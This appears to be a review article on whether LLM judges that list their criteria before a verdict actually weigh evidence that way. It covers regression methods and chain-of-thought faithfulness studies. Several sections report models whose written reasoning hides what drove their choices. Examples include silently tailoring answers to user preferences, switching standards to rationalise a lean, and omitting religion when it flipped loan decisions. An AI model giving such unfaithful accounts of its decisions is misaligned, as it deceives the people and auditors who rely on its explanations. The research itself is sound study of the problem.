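# Does Making a Model State Its Criteria First Change How It Weighs Evidence?

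## Stated criteria, revealed weights and how they are compared

Large language models increasingly act as judges, a role in which researchers call them LLM judges. They grade exam answers, compare other models' outputs, screen job applicants and settle users' dilemmas. The people who write their instructions often tell them to state their criteria before giving a verdict, or give them a list of criteria to read first. Both practices count as criteria-first prompting. They are appealing because a judge with criteria in front of it should apply them, and anyone who reads the criteria should learn what the verdict was based on. Whether either happens has to be tested, and psychologists developed most of the tools for doing so by studying human judges, decades before language models existed.

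*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of bias in résumé screening, used a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert hiring manager, gives it a job description and two résumés, and asks for a verdict of A, B or tie. A longer version of the prompt asks for a rationale of two or three sentences before the verdict. Suppose an employer also tells the model to list its criteria first, with the importance of each. The model writes that the score on a skills test counts three times as much as the polish of the application, but then picks the applicant with the weaker score and the more polished application.

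One choice like this is weak evidence, because the winner may have been ahead on some other criterion, or the model might give the opposite answer on a second run. But the case raises two questions that people easily confuse. The descriptive question is whether the list matches the way the model chooses, which we can test by comparing the list with many verdicts. The causal question is whether the model would have chosen differently if nobody had asked for a list, and answering it requires verdicts made both with and without one. A model could list its criteria accurately and still choose exactly as it would have anyway. Writing the list could also move the model's verdicts some way toward the stated criteria, while the model still weighed polish far more heavily than it stated.

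### Terms

A cue is any feature of a case that may influence a judgment, such as a test score, years of experience, the length of an answer or the name on a résumé. A judgment policy is the way a judge turns cues into verdicts across many cases. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, treat it as the component of judgment that stays consistent across occasions and reflects the judge's goals, values, training and experience.

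The revealed weight of a cue is how much it moves the verdicts, estimated from the verdicts themselves. The stated weight is how much the judge says the cue counts. Self-insight is the match between the two. (The word suggests an inner faculty, but the measure requires only two sets of numbers, so it applies to a language model as easily as to a person.)

In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) collected stated weights by asking judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information they had used. Judges understood the task easily, and they turned their own impressions into numbers, so nobody else had to interpret what they said. Hoffman conceded that the method loses something when a judge does not believe that any weighted sum describes how he works. Ranking the pieces of information is easier still but gives less detail, because splits of 60 to 40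 and 90 to 10 produce the same ranking.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading, with or without weights. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 21 LLM judges, points out that a rubric that only names criteria leaves the judge to decide how much each one matters and to resolve conflicts between them. If the hiring model had written only "test score, polish", almost any choice would have fit its list. Because it also gave a ratio of three to one, someone can check whether its choices match the weights it stated.

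### The lens model and policy capturing

The standard way of checking comes from Egon Brunswik, an Austro-Hungarian psychologist who worked mainly on perception. Brunswik held that an organism has no direct access to the thing it wants to know about and has to rely on several nearby cues, which are fallible and often overlap. His lens model puts the thing itself on one side, the judgment on the other and the cues in between. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how Hammond, Brunswik's student, carried the model over to clinical judgment in 1955. In one of the studies behind that paper, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from Rorschach inkblot tests. Hammond described each clinician's estimates as a weighted sum of four cues:

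$$J = b_0 + \sum_i b_i C_i$$

$J$ is the judgment, $C_i$ is the value of cue $i$, $b_i$ is its weight and $b_0$ is a constant that sets the general level of the judgments. Each clinician's weighted sum, fitted on 39 of the patients, predicted that clinician's estimates for the other 39 with a median correlation of 0.85.

This work led to a method called policy capturing. The researcher picks the cues, builds or collects a set of cases in which they vary, gets a verdict on every case, and regresses the verdicts on the cues. The coefficients are the revealed weights. In a study of bail decisions that Dhami and Mumpower use as their example, 81 British judges decided 41 hypothetical cases described by nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. The researchers repeated seven of the cases to check each judge's consistency and held back another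 seven to test the fitted policy. The judges ranked the cues by importance only after they had decided all the cases.

The routine transfers to language models almost unchanged, except that a model can judge far more cases than a magistrate. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) generated 10,800 freelancer profiles and 16 project briefs, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the chance of a hire for all 172,800 pairings. A weighted sum of the profile's attributes accounted for 90 percent of the variance in the scores.

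Where a true answer exists, researchers can regress it on the same cues and compare the two sides of the lens. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a meta-analysis of lens-model studies, give the resulting equation:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

Achievement, $r_a$, is the correlation between judgments and true answers. $R_e$ is how well the cues predict the true answers, and $R_s$ is how well they predict the judgments. $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of the two fitted sums, so it is high when the judge's weights suit the task. The last term, usually small, covers agreement between judgments and true answers that the weighted sums don't capture. Because $G$ and $R_s$ are separate factors, a judge can become more accurate by weighing the cues better or by applying the same weights more consistently. If accuracy rises after a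 judge lists criteria, the gain alone does not show which of these happened.

Many of the questions LLM judges decide, such as which of two applicants is better, have no true answer to compare the judgment with. In those cases, researchers model only how the judge's decisions depend on the evidence.

### Two applicants, three sets of weights

A choice between two applicants is not a score, so the weighted sum needs a small adaptation. Give each applicant a value $V = \sum_i b_i C_i$, and let the difference between the values set the probability of the choice:

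$$P(X \text{ beats } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_X - V_Y)}}$$

In this logistic form, equal values give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as X's value rises further above the other applicant's. Researchers often add a constant to the difference to account for any tendency to favour the applicant presented first.

Suppose applicant X has a test score of 0.8 and 0.3 for polish, applicant Y has 0.5 and 0.7, and the model's revealed weight on each criterion is 2. X is worth 2.2 and Y 2.4, so the model chooses Y with a probability of about 0.55. Now suppose the model states, before choosing, that test score counts three times as much as polish.

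If the statement takes effect, the weights might become 3 and 1. X is then worth 2.7 and Y 2.2, so X wins with a probability of about 0.62. This change in the importance of score relative to polish is reweighting, and in this pair it is large enough to reverse the favourite.

Suppose instead that the weights become 4 and 4. Y still wins, now with a probability of about 0.60. The two cues predict the verdicts better than before, and someone who only checked whether repeated runs agree would see a slight improvement. But score and polish still count equally, so the model has become more consistent without changing their relative weight, and the claim of three to one is as wrong as it was before.

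Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that doubling all the weights on the measured cues in a choice model is mathematically the same as halving the random part of an option's value, which stands for everything the researcher left out. The two are equivalent because value has no natural unit. Choice modellers call the overall size of the weights the scale.

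So "more consistent" here means only that the measured cues govern the choice more and unmeasured influences govern it less. Suppose the applicants' names had been swaying the model, the researcher had left names out of the regression, and writing criteria made the model ignore them. The weights on score and polish would probably both rise, and the result would look like a pure gain in consistency even though names had lost their influence. Researchers can guard against this by including the suspected irrelevant cues in the regression from the start.

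Economists have disagreed about how well scale can be separated from relative weights. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* examines the proposal that much of the apparent difference in consumers' tastes is a difference in scale, meaning that all of one person's weights are larger or smaller than another's by the same factor. Hess and Train reply that no available model can separate differences in scale from other reasons why people's weights vary together. This is less of a problem when comparing one language model under two prompts, because each fit gives the ratio of the weight on score to the weight on polish, though it remains uncertain why both weights rose.

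### Measuring the match and the change

Relative weights express each weight as a share of the total, so the overall scale no longer matters. Weights of 2 and 2 or 4 and 4 both become 50 and 50 percent, while 3 and 1 become 75 and 25, the split the model stated. Shares still depend on the units of each cue, since a test marked out of 100 gets a much smaller coefficient than the same test marked from 0 to 1. Researchers therefore standardise the cues first or compare the effects of realistic changes in each.

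The name also covers more than one formula, and their results are not interchangeable. Hoffman defined the relative weight of a cue as its standardised coefficient times its correlation with the judgments, divided by $R^2$, the proportion of variance that the regression explains. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, define it as a cue's share of the coefficient vector after scaling the vector to length one.

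Cosine similarity compares whole sets of weights at once. It treats each set as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions, 0 when the arrows are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The arrows' lengths don't affect it, so (2, 2) and (4, 4) have a cosine of 1.

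Weller and Barkett used cosine similarity to compare ten models with the European Court of Human Rights on 1,000 fair-trial cases, each coded as 45 yes-or-no features. They fitted one set of weights to the court's decisions and another to each model's. The cosine between the court's weights and a model's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. The same calculation can compare a model's stated weights with its revealed weights.

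High cosines can mislead, though. The cosine between (2, 2) and (3, 1) is 0.89, yet the two policies favour different applicants. When every weight is positive, the cosine can't fall below 0, so only the upper half of its range from -1 to 1 is available. A cosine between cue weights also omits the constant, which reflects the judge's general leniency. In a second study, on German credit decisions, Weller and Barkett found that two models had almost the same cosine with the bank's policy (both close to zero), but one approved 68 percent of applicants and the other 5.5 percent.

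The swap test needs no regression. The researcher exchanges one cue between two options, holds everything else fixed, and counts how many verdicts change. Applied to X and Y, it gives these probabilities of X winning, with the change in percentage points in brackets:

| Weights (score, polish) | Original pair | Test scores swapped | Polish swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 (−25) | 0.80 (+35) |
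| 3, 1 | 0.62 | 0.21 (−41) | 0.79 (+16) |
| 4, 4 | 0.40 | 0.06 (−34) | 0.94 (+54) |

A researcher who swapped only the test scores would see a larger effect after the statement in either case, 41 or 34 points against 25, and could easily conclude that the model now gives the test more weight. Swapping polish as well distinguishes the two cases, because its effect shrinks under reweighting and grows under greater consistency. The top row also shows that two cues with equal weights can have different effects. Polish has the larger effect there because the applicants differ more on it.

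Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, ran swaps of this kind on 13 models. They gave each model two contradictory sources, one with a better record of past accuracy, then exchanged the records and measured the change in the share of choices for one of the two answers. Flips in opposite directions cancel in this measure, which a count of changed verdicts would avoid. In a separate conversation, they asked the model which source had been more reliable. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.4 both identified the better source every time, but the swap moved the share by the full 100 points for GPT-6 Sol and by 6 points for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 99 percent of cases, and its share moved by 33 points. Qwen3.8-27B was right in 99.5 percent, and its share did not move at all. A model can therefore recognise a cue and give it no weight, so a model correctly listing a criterion is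 poor evidence that the criterion had any effect.

### Where fitted weights mislead

Real cues are often correlated. Applicants with high test scores often have polished applications, for example, and when two cues rise and fall together, the verdicts contain little information about which one mattered. In an extreme case from Hoffman, one cue correlates 0.40 with the judgments, another does not correlate with them at all, and the two cues correlate 0.71 with each other. Regression assigns them standardised weights of 0.80 and −0.57. The regression would give the same −0.57 even if the judge had never seen the second cue, so the negative weight doesn't show that the judge penalises it. Hoffman's relative weights are 1 and 0, which is the sensible answer here.

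The choice of index also matters in less extreme situations. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) fitted the policies of 14 people under three patterns of correlation between the cues. Raw weights, meaning the change in the rating per unit of the cue, were stable, but standardised weights and simple correlations changed with the set of cases. A comparison of a model's weights with and without a criteria list should therefore use the same cases both times.

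A better solution is to design the test cases so that the attributes aren't correlated, as Hoffmann and colleagues did by generating every combination of them. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) starts from a baseline résumé for each job, removes up to three required qualifications or adds up to three preferred ones in every combination, and estimates how each edit affects the score and the shortlisting decision.

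Weights estimated from tidy, artificial profiles may not hold for the documents that a deployed judge reads. In *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks* (2002), forty recruiters judged either sixty actual résumés or short profiles of the same applicants. They used the cues differently in the two formats, and the profile judgments were easier to predict.

A weighted sum can also fail to capture how a judge combines criteria. A judge may ignore polish above some threshold, or count it only when the test scores are close. Hoffman describes a psychologist who claimed to use a similar policy, counting certain pairs of traits only when both were extreme. Hoffman built a model from this description, and it correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's judgments, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Weighted sums often fit well even when judges believe their policies are complex.

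When an additive formula predicts judgments less well, repeating cases helps show whether the judge was inconsistent or followed a pattern the formula misses. For one of Hoffman's judges, the formula predicted about as well as the judge's inconsistency allowed. For another, about 18 percent of the variance remained unexplained after a correction for inconsistency. Hoffmann and colleagues scored each pair three times and found that the scores varied for only 2.5 percent of pairs. The tenth of the variance that their formula missed therefore probably mostly reflects thresholds or combinations that an additive formula cannot express.

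The researcher and the judge may also mean different things by a cue. If the regression measures "polish" by counting spelling errors but the model judges it by layout, the stated and fitted weights will differ however good the model's self-insight is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) warn in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that a poor match between the two can reflect missing insight, inconsistent judgment or mismeasured attributes.

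Cao and colleagues partly avoid the problem by taking the cue values from the judge itself. They had each model compare two responses on 87 attributes, one at a time, and then fitted weights that predict its overall choice from those comparisons. Judges that picked different winners still agreed on about 86 percent of the attribute comparisons, so much of their disagreement probably comes from the weights. Separating the comparisons from the weights is useful for studying criteria lists, because a list might change how polished a model thinks an application is without changing how much weight it gives to polish.

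None of these methods uncovers the process that produces a verdict. Hoffman pointed out that two formulas can describe different procedures and still predict the same judgments perfectly. For positive numbers, for example, $X + Y$ and $\sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$ always give the same result. He called such descriptions paramorphic, a term from mineralogy for crystals with the same chemistry but different structures. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise write that their model behaves "as if" it applied a weighted sum, and Cao and colleagues note that fitted weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation.

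With human judges, the analysis has to stop there. *Represented but misread* (2026) observes that researchers can examine a language model's internal representations directly, and proposes splitting the judge's side of the lens into two stages, in which the model first encodes a text's cues and then reads its answer out of that encoding. A revealed weight near zero could come from a failure at either stage. Knowing which stage failed is important for explaining why a criteria list had no effect, but hardly necessary for deciding whether a list changes the verdicts, since the verdicts define the weight.

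## Why stating criteria might change a judgment, and what a test must separate

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. When the hiring model lists its criteria first, the list becomes part of the input to its choice. The list can then influence the choice, but it might not, because the two résumés are also in the input.

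### Four accounts

According to the conditioning account, a model's written criteria influence its later choices, so its revealed weights move toward the stated ones. For example, after stating that test score counts three times as much as polish, the model chooses applicants who fit that statement, much as a person who has announced a rule may feel committed to it.

On the rationalisation account, the model already favours one applicant after reading the résumés, and then writes criteria that suit that applicant. The criteria therefore match its verdict in each case, but the weight it gives to each kind of evidence across many cases doesn't change.

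A third possibility is that a written list leaves out the tacit part of the policy, which the judge applies but cannot put into words. The judge would then give more weight to cues that are easy to name and less to the others, whether or not the others were useful.

Finally, the effect may be generic. In that case, any extra text or pause for reflection would change the verdict, and a paragraph about the weather would have the same effect as a list of criteria.

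Suppose the hiring model also responds to a third cue that it never names, which is how well an applicant's past jobs fit together. Without a list, score, polish and career fit have 40, 40 and 20 percent of the total weight. The model then writes its three-to-one list, which leaves out career fit. In a second run the researcher reverses the ratio in the list before the model goes on to its verdict, and in a third, irrelevant text takes the list's place. With invented numbers, the accounts predict these shares:

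| Account | List says 3 to 1 | List edited to 1 to 3 | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 54, 34, 12 | 34, 54, 12 | 40, 40, 20 |
| Rationalisation | 40, 40, 20 | 40, 40, 20 | 40, 40, 20 |
| Loss of the tacit part | 45, 45, 10 | 45, 45, 10 | 40, 40, 20 |
| Generic effect | 44, 36, 20 | 44, 36, 20 | 44, 36, 20 |

Career fit loses weight under both conditioning and the loss of the tacit part, but the weight of score relative to polish follows the list only under conditioning. More than one account can be true, since a list might steer the verdict a little while the extra text shifts it separately.

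A model's stated criteria may already match how it weighs evidence. If it says score matters three times as much as polish, and it already weighed them that way without a list, conditioning and rationalisation both predict no change. A null result is therefore informative only when the stated weights differ from those revealed by the model's judgments without a list.

### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

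A criteria list is a short piece of written reasoning, or chain-of-thought. Researchers call such reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one through the written text and a shortcut that bypasses it. Altering the text and checking for a change in the answer shows whether the model uses the first route.

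In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much a 175-billion-parameter model's answers depended on its written reasoning, using eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems. On seven of the eight tasks, a smaller model changed its answers after reasoning more often than the large one, which suggests that models rely on written reasoning when they can't solve the task without it. The gain in accuracy from reasoning was a poor measure of how much the reasoning affected answers. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet it affected answers more than on any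 other task except algebra. Stating criteria may likewise change many verdicts while leaving accuracy the same.

More recent work identifies when a model settles on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated the model's answer after each step of its reasoning. The answer typically went from temporary guesses to a stable choice, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended, and the remaining steps did not change its probability. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on easier tasks, a model's internal activations often reveal the final answer early, while the text still reads as though the question were open.

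Some decisions come even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the model would call an external tool. In some cases the classifier succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision flipped the behaviour in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model then often wrote reasoning that supported the new decision.

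Choosing between two résumés is probably more like the science questions than the algebra, because a model can prefer an applicant without working through intermediate results. If so, criteria lists are more likely than mathematical reasoning to be rationalisations.

### Whether it reports what moved the answer

The text a model writes can influence its answer and still omit other influences. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues placed an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about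 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

LLM judges show the same gap. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one of two answers as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, though GPT-4o never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57 percent of its explanations, but its choices still moved by 32 points, so mentioning the irrelevant dates did not stop them from affecting its judgment. These are older models, and they had to give their choice before their reason, so the experiment provides little evidence about reasons written first.

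*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test in which the reasoning did come first. Fifteen open-weight models answered questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. There were 5,000 prompts with a cue to the user's own leanings and 100 without. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, and it either summarised the preference or left the model to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history. An automated judge checked whether the answer took the user's side and, in a separate pass without seeing the answer, whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the response.

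If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $R$ is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, the share that follow it silently is

$$U = F(1 - R)$$

If $F$ is 0.5 and $R$ is 0.6, for instance, a fifth of all answers follow the preference without any record of it. In the study, $F$ ranged from 0.43 to 0.58 across the four conditions. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool cues on every model. The models had probably not overlooked the cues, because each of the 11 that Gema and colleagues questioned directly identified the preference more than 80 percent of the time.

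Two other results are relevant to criteria-first prompting. One version of the prompt told models to attribute relevant information to its source and state how each source had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool and user cues on seven models, but on four of them this was mostly because silent adoption of cues in the user's message became more common. With more reasoning effort, the two GPT-OSS models recorded the decision in their reasoning more often, but their answers followed the preference about as often as before. The models seem to have described an unchanged policy better, although longer reasoning also gives the judge more text in which to find an admission. The study measured what the models reported in their reasoning and did not test whether the reasoning caused the answer.

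### Criteria that follow the verdict

Models' answers to pairs of opposite questions offer the closest parallel to criteria written to fit a verdict. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". When asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and answered no. When asked the reverse, it switched standards, arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no.

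Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions only when the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least half and its errors matched its general lean toward yes or no. They flagged between 0.04 percent of pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, and 13 percent, for GPT-4o-mini. They concede that rewording a question might lead a model to recall different facts, but the lean could be partly predicted from the model's activations before the reasoning began.

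Decisions about people show a similar shift. In a loan experiment, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, varied one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and when a decision flipped, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when rejecting and as outweighed by creditworthiness when approving. "Debt ratio" would have belonged on a criteria list for either decision, and the list would have hidden the change in how much it counted. (The procedure discards any feature that the reasoning cites in more than 30 percent of cases, so it finds omissions without showing how common they are.)

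Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a cue does not make the text idle. Let $x$ be a question and $x_h$ the same question with a hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning that the model writes for each. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

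The indirect effect is the hint's influence on the answer through the model's reasoning. To measure it, Zaman and Srivastava pasted reasoning written under the hint into a prompt without the hint, using only reasoning that never mentioned it. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three tasks, and similar effects appeared in several tests of two larger models.

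A criteria list could work the same way. A model that leans toward the more polished applicant might put "professional presentation" at the top of its list, which might then strengthen that preference. Deleting the list would change some verdicts, even though the list was a rationalisation and did not move the weights toward anything new. To establish the conditioning account, a test must therefore show both that the list affects verdicts and that it moves the weights toward the stated criteria.

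### What a judge cannot put into words

The third account is based on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowing, which he wrote about in 1958 and later summed up as "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise faces and drive through traffic without being able to state the rules they follow. An experienced recruiter may likewise respond to something in a career history that she would never think to write down.

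Barez and colleagues describe a small, similar case in a language model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it internally used, in part, a kind of lookup for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

An incomplete description does harm only if the judge then relies on it, so this account assumes some of the steering that the conditioning account proposes. Psychologists have looked for such harm in people who analyse their reasons before choosing.

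Whether the loss is bad depends on which cues the list leaves out. An employer should welcome less weight on an applicant's name, but the verdicts get worse if a sound impression of career fit loses weight. In that case, where true answers exist, the $G$ of the lens model equation should fall.

### Text of any kind

The generic account looked weak in 2023, when Lanham and colleagues replaced reasoning with dots and saw no gain in accuracy. But newer models can benefit from meaningless text. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 counting tokens raised one model's accuracy from 27.3 to 35.6 percent on a task that requires combining two facts. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, which is also where a criteria list usually goes.

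The type of filler matters greatly. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), lists of animals, fruits or colours cut accuracy on multiplication problems from 90.6 percent to nearly zero, partly because the model stopped giving its answers in the required form. Irrelevant text can also change how much weight a model gives a cue. Zhang and colleagues found that length-matched padding cut the effect of presentation order from 41.8 to 16.0 percentage points in one Qwen model and from 26.7 to 11.7 in another. Without a length-matched padding control, researchers could easily attribute to the criteria a change that padding would also have produced.

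### Perceiving a cue and weighing it

A list can also change a verdict without changing the weights. In the earlier example, where both cues had a weight of 2, applicant Y led X by 2.4 to 2.2. Suppose that writing "polish" on a list leads the model to examine Y's application more closely, detect some clumsy formatting and lower its impression of Y's polish from 0.7 to 0.4. Y's total falls to 1.8, so X now wins with a probability of about 0.60, although both weights are still 2. Cao and colleagues call forming the impressions perception and weighting them prioritisation.

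Regressing verdicts on cues the researcher has measured cannot always tell these apart. If a list made the model perceive every difference in polish as half as large, the fitted weight on polish would halve, just as it would if the model gave polish half as much weight. The researcher can separate them by fitting the verdicts to the model's own ratings of each cue, much as Cao and colleagues did, and collecting those ratings both with and without the list. The ratings should come from a separate conversation, because rating the cues just before the verdict also presents the model with criteria.

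### The arms of a fair test

Comparing verdicts with and without a list mixes all four accounts together. Separating them takes several arms, run on the same cases:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text of equal length against no criteria | The generic effect |
| Self-stated criteria against irrelevant text | Conditioning if the weights move toward the list, rationalisation if they stay put |
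| Supplied criteria against irrelevant text | Conditioning, with a list that the researcher controls |
| Supplied criteria with and without a hard-to-name cue | Loss of the tacit part |
| Another judge's criteria against the judge's own | Whether verdicts follow the list or the judge's existing policy |
| Criteria written before against after seeing the case | Rationalisation |

The arm without criteria is hard to set up because many current models reason before they answer and may list criteria without being asked. Researchers can suppress the reasoning, as *Reading Between the Dots* did for one model by filling in an empty reasoning block, or at least record it in every arm. The irrelevant text should appear where the list would and leave the answer format unchanged. If the model writes its own criteria, it should also write the control text, perhaps a neutral summary of each application,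 so that both arms involve some reflection on the case.

Supplied criteria let the researcher reverse the ratio and see whether the weights reverse with it. But a supplied list is also an instruction, and a model may follow it for that reason alone. Pasting another judge's list where the model's own would appear removes most of this difference between supplied and self-written criteria. If the borrowed list moves the weights toward the other judge's priorities and the model's own list doesn't change them, written criteria can steer this model. In that case, either its own list accurately described how it already weighed evidence, or the model followed an existing preference instead of the list. The researcher can distinguish these by comparing the model's list with the weights revealed in the arm without criteria.

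Criteria written before the model sees the applicants cannot be chosen to favour one of them. If the model then weighs the evidence as it did without the list, it has ignored its criteria, which is a different failure from rationalisation. Criteria written afterwards may differ for good reasons, since a language requirement hardly matters once it is clear that both applicants meet it. A better check than comparing the two lists is to swap the applicants' test scores and ask for the criteria again. The model is still comparing the same two scores, so the swap gives it no reason to change how much scores count. If it ranks "test score" higher whenever the applicant it favours has the higher score, it is fitting its criteria to its verdict.

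## Comparing what people say they weigh with what their judgments show

In 1971, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed research on how people combine several pieces of information, or cues, into one judgment. Some of the studies asked judges how much weight they gave each cue and compared the answers with weights fitted to their judgments. The judges overstated how much they relied on minor cues and did not realise how few cues drove their decisions. For example, a recruiter might divide 100 points among four cues as 40, 30, 20 and 10, when the weights fitted to her decisions are 80, 15, 5 and 0.

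Participants in these early studies often judged more than 100 cases before stating their weights. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, suspect that judging so many cases tired people and led them to take shortcuts, such as comparing options on the most important cue and looking at the next one only to break a tie. If so, the long task caused some of the lopsided weights that participants failed to report.

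Stockbrokers were among the first experts to take part in these studies. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two brokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors taken from Standard & Poor's reports. For both brokers, the effect of one factor often depended on the values of others. For instance, a high dividend might count in favour of a mature company but against a young one. A broker who judges this way can't give a single correct weight for dividends.

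Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972), in *Analyzing the use of information in investment decision making*, recommended such methods to investment researchers. They mention the hope that making analysts turn vague opinions into explicit quantities will let other people observe and test their thinking. The same hope lies behind criteria-first prompting. Researchers still cite the paper as a classic comparison of stated and fitted weights. But because their sample and cases were limited, Slovic and colleagues asked readers to treat the experiment as an illustration of the method, so it can't support a general claim about self-insight.

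Harries, Evans and Dennis applied this comparison to doctors' treatment decisions. Accurate descriptions matter in practice because a doctor who misdescribes how she prescribes may teach her trainees a policy she doesn't follow.

### Reports about a single choice

Much of psychologists' doubt about self-knowledge comes from a different kind of experiment. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often misreport what influenced them and explain their own behaviour no more accurately than an outside observer could. In their view, people who get it right have applied a common-sense theory of what should matter that happens to be true. In one of their experiments, people chose among four identical products, such as pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the one on the far right but cited its quality, and when asked about its position, they denied that it had played any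 part.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, dispute that this shows a lack of insight. People in the experiment inspected the row from left to right. If they compared each pair of stockings with the one before it and preferred the newer pair unless it was worse, they would always choose the rightmost pair, because the stockings were identical. The reason they gave would then be correct, since they did decide by comparing quality, and position affected only the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks liken this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, a choice nobody would attribute to the unconscious influence of the day of the week.

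Newell and Shanks propose four standards for measuring what people know about their decisions. First, people's answers shouldn't be affected by pressures that don't affect the decision, such as a wish to look good. Second, the questions should be about what actually drove the decision. Third, they should be asked during the decision or soon afterwards. Fourth, people should have the same reminders available as when they decided. Judging past work by these standards, Newell and Shanks found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas they reviewed. Critics replied that the second standard is hard to apply, because choosing the right question requires already knowing what caused the decision.

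This defence of the participants is little help to anyone who reads explanations to audit decisions. The participants' reasons may have been accurate, but position still determined which stockings they chose, and nobody could have learned that from the reasons. A model that compares job applicants might likewise describe its comparisons correctly but leave out that the order of the résumés decided the close cases.

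The claim that observers can predict people's responses as well as the people themselves can has less support. Newell and Shanks cite several later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did.

### When the regression is at fault

Researchers who compare stated weights with fitted ones usually treat the fitted weights as correct. In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, a commentary on Newell and Shanks, Rakow (2014) instead describes the comparison as two attempts to recover the same policy, one by a statistical procedure and one by the judge. If the results disagree, either attempt could have failed.

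Rakow illustrates this with an artificial judge, a formula that used seven cues to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. Rakow and colleagues analysed its predictions with the same regression they had used for human judges, and only five of the seven cues were statistically significant. If a person had made those predictions and reported using seven cues, researchers would have said she overestimated the number.

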